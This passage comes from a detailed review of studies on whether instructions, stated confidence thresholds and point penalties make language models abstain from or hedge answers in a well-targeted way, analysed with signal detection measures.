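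Even the small rise in d′ is doubtful, because the starting value is shaky. GPT-5 mini abstained on only about 3% of the bare questions, and a false-alarm rate of 0.6% amounts to some 40 questions. If the true rate were 1.2%, the starting d′ would be 0.61, and if it were 0.3%, the starting d′ would be 1.10 and the prompt would have gained nothing. The bare-question condition also had no second stage, which leaves it unclear how the researchers decided what the model would have answered in those few cases. (An appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier of another model, GPT-5.5, so there is some doubt about which model produced the figures.)

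The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same variance for questions a model would get right as for those it would get wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested this assumption on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using token confidence as the evidence. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) for a series of thresholds gives a straight line, whose slope is 1 if the variances are equal. The slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, so the assumption holds only approximately, and the direction and size of the error depend on the model.

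For GPT-5 mini, this is enough to remove the rise. A line with a slope of 1.08 passes through both of its points, before and after the instruction. Under Cacioli's convention, which counts confident right answers as hits, the slope is 0.92, well within the range of the four open models. The published figures are therefore consistent with a prompt that moved the threshold and left sensitivity unchanged. They don't prove this, since two points can't establish the slope, and a modest gain in sensitivity is also possible.

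Grading errors can also distort these estimates, because marking a right answer wrong turns a false alarm into a hit. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to find them inside longer sentences. The rankings were no longer exact opposites after the grading was corrected.

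An instruction may also change the answers themselves, in which case d′ before and after the instruction refers to different sets of errors. Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, moves only the criterion, and found that it moves sensitivity as well. AUROC rose with temperature in all six combinations of model and question set, even as accuracy fell. This study used the faulty grader, so its exact values are uncertain. GPT-5 mini's answers seem to have changed little. Counting the forced guesses, it was right on about 46% of the bare questions and 48% of the questions with the plain prompt.

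A d′ of 1.08 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, in the middle of the range Yona and colleagues found in published results.

The same sentence affected other models differently. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, answered 70% of the PopQA questions, down from 99.9%. It declined 47% of the questions it would have gotten wrong and 16% of those it would have gotten right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from answering 96% of the questions to answering 0.2%, or about 30 in all. A developer could therefore find that the sentence works reasonably well on Gemini but is unusable on Llama.

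On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, permission to abstain did little to make GPT-5 mini's answers more accurate. The model declined 84% of the questions, but 82% of the answers it gave were still wrong, compared with 87% when it answered every question. The margins of error are wide enough that there may have been no improvement.

### Adding points, principles and a confidence score

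The prompt that Zong and colleagues propose, I-CALM, gives the model more to go on than permission. It has three components:

- The model has to state its confidence in its answer as a number between 0 and 1.
- The prompt announces a payoff for each outcome, in the main version 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. These are only words, since nobody trains the model on the points.
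- A list of principles tells it to tell the truth, treat topics with humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for its words, and honour reason and clarity.

The researchers built the prompt up in steps to see what each part contributes, starting with a version that asked for confidence and announced points for right and wrong answers but none for abstaining. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. For the last row, the researchers instead collected stated confidence with a simpler prompt and kept the most confident answers until coverage matched that of the full prompt. d′ and c are again calculated from the published rates.

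| Method | Coverage | H | FA | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, points for right and wrong | 0.848 | 0.248 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| The same, plus 0.4 points for abstaining | 0.689 | 0.481 | 0.100 | 0.381 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the principles (full I-CALM) | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.192 | 0.444 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.660 | 0.178 | 0.482 | 1.34 | 0.26 |

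For GPT-5 mini, the reward for abstaining and the principles both worked mainly by making the model readier to abstain. Zong and colleagues interpret the steady rise in J as evidence that each component helps the model abstain on the right questions, but d′ rises only slightly with the reward and not at all with the principles. A model with a fixed d′ of 1.2 and the three criteria in the first three rows would have J values of 0.23, 0.37 and 0.44, almost exactly the published ones. Making the model readier to abstain can still be useful, because its initial threshold was so high that it caught only a quarter of its errors.

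With the same steps, the older GPT-4o mini's d′ rose from 1.25 to 1.29 and then 1.35, and its J rose from 0.37 to 0.48. This may be a small but real gain in sensitivity. J was highest with the full prompt in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Because J depends on both sensitivity and the criterion, this consistency alone can't show that the models got better at recognising their errors.

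Of the prompt's components, the request for a number seems to matter most for sensitivity. Removing it from the full prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25% and J from 0.44 to 0.30. These rounded figures imply a d′ of about 1.0, close to that of the plain prompt and below the full prompt's 1.2. Removing the payoffs instead raised coverage to 76% and errors among the answers from 36% to 43%. Having to put a number on its answer may lead the model to make more use of whatever it can detect about its own reliability. The number might also just give it a way to express doubt without declining.

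The size of the payoffs mattered less than one would expect. In one test with GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 barely changed the error rate or the hit rate. This raises the separate question of whether models can follow a numerical threshold.

Some results for individual principles reveal a weakness in the two-stage design. When GPT-5 mini was given only the principle about making no assumptions without evidence, 36.5% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 41.8% with no principles. But its error rate over all questions, including forced guesses, rose from 55.5% to 61.4%. The most likely reason is that the principle made the model guess less well after abstaining. Wrong guesses make the earlier abstentions look justified, so H and J can improve even if the model is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

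The fairest comparison avoids the guesses and looks only at the answers a user would see, at equal coverage:

| Model (PopQA) | Coverage | Errors with I-CALM | Errors with a cutoff on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The full prompt clearly did better than the cutoff on Llama and clearly did worse on GPT-5 mini. On Gemini the difference is within the margin of error, although J is higher with the prompt (0.380) than with the cutoff (0.328). Zong and colleagues report that the prompt improves J over the cutoff by 28.7% on average. That average combines gains of 78% on Llama and 16% on Gemini with a loss of 8% on GPT-5 mini, so it depends heavily on Llama, an old and fairly weak model.

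Llama is still the best evidence that wording can improve targeting. Permission alone made it useless, but the full prompt raised its d′ to 1.34, compared with 0.70 for the cutoff on stated confidence. Worse guesses explain at most part of this improvement. Llama's error rate over all questions was about 4 percentage points higher with the full prompt than with the bare question. Even if every extra error were a careless guess, J would be about 0.37 instead of 0.49, which is still above the cutoff's 0.275. Llama's stated confidence is very poor, so its decision whether to answer may have had more room to improve on it.

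GPT-5 mini's results also show that a prompt can improve calibration without improving discrimination. The ECE of its stated confidence over all questions was 0.104 with the full prompt and 0.172 with the simpler prompt used for the cutoff, and the full prompt also gave a better Brier score. Yet the confidence collected with the simpler prompt was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. The gap was larger on SimpleQA-Verified, where J at equal coverage was 0.225 for the cutoff and 0.108 for the full prompt, even though the full prompt again had the lower ECE. For this model, then, I-CALM made stated confidence more realistic, but a developer who wanted fewer errors at the same coverage would have done better to collect confidence with the simpler prompt and apply a cutoff afterwards.

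Cacioli's corrected results suggest why a cutoff can do so well. Across the four open models, the more a model's confidence revealed about whether its answers were correct, the more accuracy it gained from withholding low-confidence answers, without exception. Overall accuracy did not predict the gain. Four models are very few for a ranking, but the result would be expected under signal detection theory.

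### Questions that nobody could answer from the image

Researchers have also tested abstention prompts on questions that, unlike the factual ones above, have no answer. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests one on LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The paper's main subject is a way of changing the model's activations, and the prompt serves as a comparison. It tells the model not to guess and to reply "unanswerable" when an object is missing, the question makes no sense, or the answer requires knowledge that the image does not contain.

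On UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that always includes the option "Unanswerable", the prompt raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%. If most of the lost answers became abstentions, the model was calling nearly everything unanswerable, almost regardless of the image. The clause about missing knowledge may have contributed, since it could apply to many ordinary questions about a picture.

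The prompt did better on MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. The share of pairs earning credit rose from 24.6% to 37.7% when the right option was missing, and from 37.2% to 50.5% when the options did not fit the question. It fell from 53.4% to 52.3% when the question did not fit the image. Hasanov and colleagues attribute the gains to "a broad shift towards caution rather than selective abstention".

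That explanation is compatible with the higher scores. If a model answers much too readily, lowering its threshold for abstaining helps it get more pairs right, as long as it has some ability to tell the two versions apart. Once the threshold is low enough, lowering it further loses more correct answers than it gains in correct abstentions. LLaVA already abstained on 78% of the questions that did not fit the image, and the prompt did not help on those questions.

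Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model that also handles images, followed the same pattern on text-only questions. On mathematical problems, the prompt raised correct abstention from 71.0% to 82.4% and lowered accuracy on the solvable ones by less than 4 points. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several facts to reach an answer, the prompt lowered accuracy by 12 points and raised correct abstention by less than 8 points. Without the prompt, the model already abstained on 83% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions.

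### The wording of the option and the setting

If an instruction mainly moves a threshold, small changes in wording might move it too. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions after replacing the right answer with an option to abstain, worded as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". The remaining options were all wrong, so the models should have abstained every time.

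On difficult cases from a medical journal, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between three wrong diagnoses and a fourth option. It chose the fourth option more than 50% of the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Picking at random would give 25%. Averaged over all the models, the three phrases ranked in the same order on each of the three question sets. The medical content stayed the same, so the preference must come from the wording and what it implies. A model that had ruled out every diagnosis might reasonably prefer "None of the Above", which makes a stronger claim than "I don't know", but that can't explain why models so often chose a wrong diagnosis over the other two phrases.

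Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out every answer and the second if they were too uncertain to decide. On average, the models chose "I don't know" for 5% to 9% of the questions, depending on the set, and a wrong answer for 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Only 4 of the 17 models moved choices from the other options to the new one, as one would expect.

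Some models gave more wrong answers once "I don't know" was available. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the journal cases but fell by 2 points on questions from the US medical licensing examination. Changes of this size could be chance, since each set had 400 questions and the answers were somewhat random. The models' low use of the option is much firmer evidence, because randomness could not plausibly hide a real readiness to choose it.

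However, the study can't separate sensitivity from criterion. It offered the option to abstain only when the right answer was absent, so the test could produce hits but not false alarms. More models might also choose "None of the Above" over a right answer if both were offered.

Dong and colleagues measured how much of each model's apparent caution was just a bias toward the word "No" by also asking each question in three reversed wordings, in which "No" meant acting. The bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution in three Qwen3.5 models and one GLM model, while the other 12 models stayed cautious after the correction. An evaluator of instructions to admit ignorance could likewise vary the phrase the model must use and check whether a change in abstention persists.

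Caution also depends on what the user seems to want. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six scenarios in which companies' use of AI was correlated with an outcome but causation was not established. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, each model avoided a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of its responses. When the prompt asked for practical advice on the same facts, each did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. For practical prompts that asked for a recommendation or a rationale, just 1 response in 200 avoided a causal conclusion.

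After the models gave practical answers, Okumura added one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Caution returned in 71.4% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently produce the right caveats all along, but the request for advice had suppressed them. This is encouraging for developers, since a short instruction restored substantive caveats. However, it pointed the models to the exact flaw in their reasoning, which is more help than "say so if you are unsure". The evidence was also too weak to justify a causal conclusion in any scenario. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the same sentence would have added caveats to sound conclusions just as often.

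Recent comparisons between models have a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that a model should be unable to answer or would probably struggle with. The questions concern invented entities, events after the model's training ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. The researchers measured how often each model abstained or hedged, how often it avoided an unhedged false claim, and how well calibrated its stated confidence was when it answered without a hedge. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, even though the models were almost perfect at finding information that a document did contain.

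A model that declined every question would get full marks on the first two scores, so a high total could come from declining too readily as easily as from good judgment. The third score, calibration on the questions a model does answer, is harder to raise that way. Şenol and colleagues found no reliable link between it and the first two, though with only 14 models they could have missed one.

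## Whether models follow a stated confidence threshold

A prompt that only permits "I don't know" doesn't specify how much doubt justifies that answer. A more precise prompt states a confidence threshold, for example "answer only if you are more than 75% sure". An evaluator can then change the threshold and see whether the model's decisions to answer change with it.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because some guesses are right, a model that admits its uncertainty scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The model in the earlier example, with 80% confidence on 60 questions and 30% on the other 40, scores 60 if it answers everything. If it declines the 40 doubtful questions, it makes 28 fewer errors but scores only 48.

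Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmark scoring is a large part of why models still state falsehoods confidently after training that should have made them do so less. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a falsehood. The incentive to guess is clearest in multiple-choice tests. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a random guess on a four-option test like MMLU earns 0.25 points on average, while declining to answer earns zero.

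The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a threshold t in the prompt and score the answers to match. In a later version of their rule, from 2026, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then

average score for answering = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

score for abstaining = t

so answering pays exactly when p > t. The 2025 paper uses an equivalent scale. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t leaves a right answer at 1 point, moves abstention to 0, and turns a wrong answer into a penalty of t/(1 − t). Neither step changes which choice is better. The table applies this scale to the model in the example, which would score 0 by declining everything.

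| Threshold t | Penalty t/(1 − t) | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers only the 60 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 48 | answer all |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 36 | answer the 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 12 | answer the 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −60 | decline all |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some school examinations have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the threshold explicitly, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this practice, not just specialised tests of hallucination. When the prompt states the threshold, the same policy is best at every threshold. An evaluator can check whether a model follows it by comparing accuracy and errors across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

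### What following a threshold requires

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks the task into three requirements:

1. Abstention has to be an available reply.
2. The model has to apply the threshold to a probability of being right.
3. The model needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to use it.

Telling a model "you may say 'I don't know'" only makes that reply available. It can still make the model abstain much more often, and so appear to follow the stated confidence threshold.

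Nobody can observe the model's own probability directly, so Moon tests a consequence of the rule. If the model's estimates don't depend on the threshold, raising t can only turn answers into abstentions, so coverage must not rise and the model must never decline a question at 50% but answer it at 90%. A model that fails either check is not following the rule, but a model could pass both without following it, for example by declining every question.

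### Twelve small open models

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Three came from each of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Half of the 1,000 questions were trivia and half came from PopQA. The prompt stated the rule in the 2026 wording, in which an abstention is worth t.

With the threshold at 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored worse than they would have by declining every question, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question on the penalty scale. These losses alone don't show that the checkpoints ignored the rule. They got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when Moon made them answer everything, and a model with low accuracy can lose points in several ways.

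On 500 of the questions, Moon also added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates:

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. Moon's main results on the threshold held when a simple rule-based grader replaced the language model that graded the replies.

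Abstention did not rise with the threshold even without the line, where it had plenty of room to rise. The flat second row alone would not show that the models ignored the threshold, because abstention there was already at 93% and the models could have given nearly every answer less than a 50% chance. Moon also tested four other open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

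Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Without the line, the average checkpoint declined 13.5% of the questions at one of the five thresholds but answered them at a higher one, and the worst did so on 40.1%. Some of these reversals may not be failures to follow the threshold, because changing the threshold might have changed the model's confidence in its answer, and small changes in a prompt can flip a close decision. With the line, reversals were much rarer, mostly because the models declined almost everything at every threshold.

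Changing the rule's wording affected abstention more than changing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and stating it as point penalties produced 24%. Simply permitting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%. Similarly, Zong and colleagues found with I-CALM that offering a reward for abstaining mattered far more than the size of the penalty for errors.

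### When the model does not have to estimate its own accuracy

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate to compare it with. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt showed a question with the model's own earlier answer, stated that the answer had a c% probability of being correct, gave the threshold rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The measure of responsiveness compares how likely the model is to give the answer, G(c, t), at two thresholds:

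E = average over c = 60, 70, 80, 85 of [G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9)] − average over c = 20, 40, 95 of [G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9)]

For probabilities from 60% to 85%, a model following the rule would answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. For 20%, 40% and 95%, the right decision is the same at both thresholds, so subtracting the second average removes any general drift. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The average score was 0.037. A model that responded gradually to the threshold would also score well below 1, but 0.037 is low even for a gradual response.

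Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability stated in the prompt, so their low scores partly reflect disagreement with that number. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still barely used the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. These small models can partly compare a probability with a threshold when given only the numbers, but they do so much less when the prompt includes their own answer.

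Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a shorter test of 20 questions with the question present. Both were among the models whose abstention hardly changed with the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. A model may therefore be able to apply a threshold to a number in the prompt but not apply it to its own uncertainty.

Moon also looked for a link between stated confidence and the decision to answer. The checkpoints were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, and this difference disappeared under the rule-based grader.

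### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to compare the model's confidence with the threshold t. Moon told each model never to abstain, computed P(True) for its answer, and used graded answers to correct that score to match how often the model was right. The software then showed the answer only if the corrected score exceeded t. Raising the threshold can't increase coverage under this method. The table compares this method with the prompt that included the "I abstain" line. The gain is the average score per question minus the score for abstaining on every question, with 1 point for a right answer and t for an abstention.

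| t | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, external | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, external | Gain, prompt | Gain, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

With the prompt, the models answered a small set of questions and got just over 80% of them right, whatever the threshold was. That is too cautious for a 50% threshold and not cautious enough for 90%. The external method was clearly better at 50%, mainly because it answered many more questions. When both methods answered the same number of questions, Moon found no clear difference in which ones they chose. The difference in gain at 75% could be due to chance, and at 90% neither method did much better than declining every question.

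The correction in this table used graded answers from the same question sets as the test. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, the method answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than declining everything. It also scored 0.071 below the prompt with the "I abstain" line. This is probably because answers with the same P(True) score are less likely to be right on obscure subjects than on familiar trivia. When fitted on PopQA and applied to trivia, the method was overcautious but still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. An external threshold reliably controls how often the system answers, but a developer needs graded answers to questions like those users will ask to make a 75% threshold correspond to at least a 75% chance of being right.

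### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon then tried to train the behaviour into the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, using 2,276 trivia questions with the rule stated at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The training target was to answer when the corrected P(True) exceeded the threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75 did not appear in training, so the model had to generalise to them.

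The trained model answered 17% of the test questions at a confidence threshold of 0.3, 31% at 0.5, 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9. A model following the rule would have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. At 0.75, the trained model did no better than if it had declined every question. The training data may have contributed to this. At 0.9, the target response was an answer for only 3.3% of the training questions, so the model could succeed at that threshold by almost always declining.

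The trained behavior also depended on a prompt very close to the one used in training. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at 0.75 rose from 1% to more than 93%.

Training at four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) worked better. Coverage fell steadily, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the share of questions showing a reversal dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. At 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training, the model also scored better than declining every question would. But its decisions at an unseen threshold never matched the external rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring trained one, so it failed a test Moon had set in advance. The sentence about short replies again brought answering back up, this time to 93%. This was a single training run with 50% more examples, so it can't show whether the extra thresholds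 or the extra training caused the improvement.

Another version trained the model's stated confidence instead of its decisions. In two of the three runs, the OLMo model learned to state 29% confidence in about 99% of its answers. This made its confidence more realistic on average but useless for choosing which questions to answer.

Training went better on a Qwen model of similar size. After decision training at 0.5 and 0.9, it gained 0.088 points per question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, where the original had lost 0.054. After confidence training, its stated confidence took 14 different values, and applying a cutoff to that confidence gained 0.074. These were also single runs, but they show that the failure on OLMo 3 is not a general limit of training.

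### Larger models respond, but not accurately

Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four frontier models for the 2026 version of their work. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 none abstained enough to score as well as it would have by declining every question. Moon gave SimpleQA Verified questions to the finished versions of the four small models, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

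Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the response to a stated threshold in more detail. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 multiple-choice questions with thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The prompt asked the model to rate its confidence silently, then either give the number of its answer or output "5" to seek advice. They had already measured the model's token confidence on the same questions, without an option to abstain, and corrected it for overconfidence.

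Abstention rose with the threshold, and confidence and threshold had similarly large effects on the decision. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve to find the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it was roughly

T₅₀ = 1.80 · confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. For a model that followed the instruction, T₅₀ would equal its confidence. For GPT-4o, an answer with 80% confidence had a T₅₀ of about 46%. By the same formula, an answer with 60% confidence had a T₅₀ of about 10%, so the model would decline it half the time even when the prompt asked for only 10% confidence. The switch was also very gradual. The fitted curve implies that the threshold has to rise by about 86 percentage points to take the chance of abstaining from 20% to 80%. Some of this may be measurement error, because the researchers' score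 is only an approximation of whatever the model uses.

Among the other models, the number multiplying confidence, ideally 1, was 1.49 for a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, 1.05 for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma had hardly responded to the prompt that worked on GPT-4o, abstaining on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result comes from that favourable wording, and a developer who tried only the original prompt would have concluded that the model ignored thresholds.

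Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions lowered abstention from a baseline of 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. This is good evidence that something in the activations controls the decision. It is less certain that this is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of abstaining, so the difference may include a general tendency to abstain. The intervention also changed how often Gemma answered much more than it improved its choice of questions. As the share of questions it answered fell from 93%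 to 33.5%, accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

### Stakes stated as points

A prompt can also state the points for each outcome and leave the model to work out the threshold. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, did this with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one case a wrong answer lost a point and a right answer scored zero, so answering could only lower a model's score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models still declined only 6% to 42% of the time.

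The same models handled the arithmetic well when there was no question to answer. When Wu and colleagues described a pure gamble with four choices and the same points, the models declined it 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers therefore split the question-answering task into separate prompts that asked first for an answer, then for the probability that it was right, and finally for a decision based on that probability and the points. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, this improved GPT-4o's average score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not help GPT-4o.

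Two early reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also needed the separate prompts. Scores rose from −1.74 to −0.52 for OpenAI's o3-mini and from −1.41 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-R1, still below the zero that a model would get by declining every question. When the points favoured guessing, separate prompts lowered the average score slightly because the models still declined some questions.

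Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, responded even less. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and the penalty for an error went as high as 100, at which point answering raises the expected score only if confidence is above 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which these models were usually wrong, the abstention rate barely changed as the penalty grew. Adding an instruction to abstain "if you are not confident enough" made almost no difference.

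The models' stated confidence was also stable across penalties. When Wang and colleagues afterwards applied the correct cutoff to this confidence for penalties of 10 or more, all ten models' scores improved. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores remained negative, so declining every question would have scored higher still. Much of the improvement must have come from answering less often, since the models were badly overconfident on this test.

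GPT-5-mini's reluctance to abstain is odd, because Zong and colleagues got it to decline most of PopQA by telling it briefly that it could say "I don't know". Its flat response to penalties therefore doesn't reflect a fixed reluctance to abstain. One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues' prompt offered abstention as part of the scoring but also told the model to provide its best answer. The questions were also very different.

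### What may not carry over to current frontier models

The results in which Moon's models responded least to the threshold are the least likely to hold for the strongest current models. They come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in three families the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested adjusted to the threshold. Moon's failed training on OLMo 3 is also weak evidence about larger models, since the Qwen model of similar size did better.

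The results on larger models also date quickly. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o is from 2024, and most of the models Wang and colleagues studied are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. Newer models may well calculate expected scores without separate prompts. However, reasoning does not guarantee this, because the ten models whose abstention rates stayed flat included reasoning models, such as the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

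The sensitivity to wording seems more likely to persist, since it appeared in models of very different sizes, and Gemma either almost never abstained or responded strongly depending on the wording. A developer can check a newer model by asking it the same few hundred questions at thresholds of 50% and 90%. If it declines the same questions both times, the prompt has made it more cautious, but the developer can't control how cautious it is by changing the threshold.

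## Whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

Unlike an abstention, a hedge still gives the user an answer. Telling a model to hedge could improve faithfulness, the match between its wording and its intrinsic uncertainty, even if the model got no better at spotting its errors.

### How to score a hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned faithfulness into a number. They divide a response into assertions and give each assertion A two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability a reader would give the assertion from its wording alone. Confidence, conf(A), is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. For a response with n assertions,

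faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

To measure confidence, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times. Another language model, the judge, checks whether each new answer contradicts the original and also rates decisiveness.

Suppose a model answers that a novel "probably" came out in 1987, and 14 of the 20 new samples agree, so its confidence is 0.7. People typically read "probably" as about 70%, so decisiveness is also 0.7 and faithfulness is 1. If the model had left out "probably", decisiveness would have been 1 and faithfulness 0.7.

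Suppose the model attaches "probably" to every answer. On three questions where 20, 14 and 4 of the samples agree, faithfulness is 0.7, 1 and 0.5. The average is fairly high, at 0.73, but a reader can't tell from the wording which answer the model is least sure of.

Suppose the model gives the same wrong year in all 20 samples, without hedging. Its decisiveness and confidence are both 1, so the answer is perfectly faithful even though it is false. Matching hedges to the samples would not warn the reader of the error.

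### How well the judges agree with people

The confidence score is the more reliable half. On 100 examples, scores based on the judge's decisions had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own decisions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a much larger follow-up, found a correlation of 0.98 on 160 examples with a different judge.

Decisiveness is harder to score. Liu and colleagues inserted standard hedges into 300 short answers and compared the judge's ratings with a survey of how people read those phrases. The correlation was 0.67 with their scoring prompt and only 0.21 with the 2024 prompt. The judge rated "probably" at 0.68 with their prompt and 0.84 with the 2024 prompt, while people rated it at 0.70.

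The newer prompt also has a flaw. One of its worked examples gives a rating of 0.129 to the claim that there is "little chance that anyone other than" a named novelist directed a film. This means the novelist almost certainly directed it, so the low rating fits the words "little chance" but not the meaning of the sentence. If the test answers took the same form, the older prompt's high ratings for such phrases may have been more sensible. This matters less for common hedges such as "I think".

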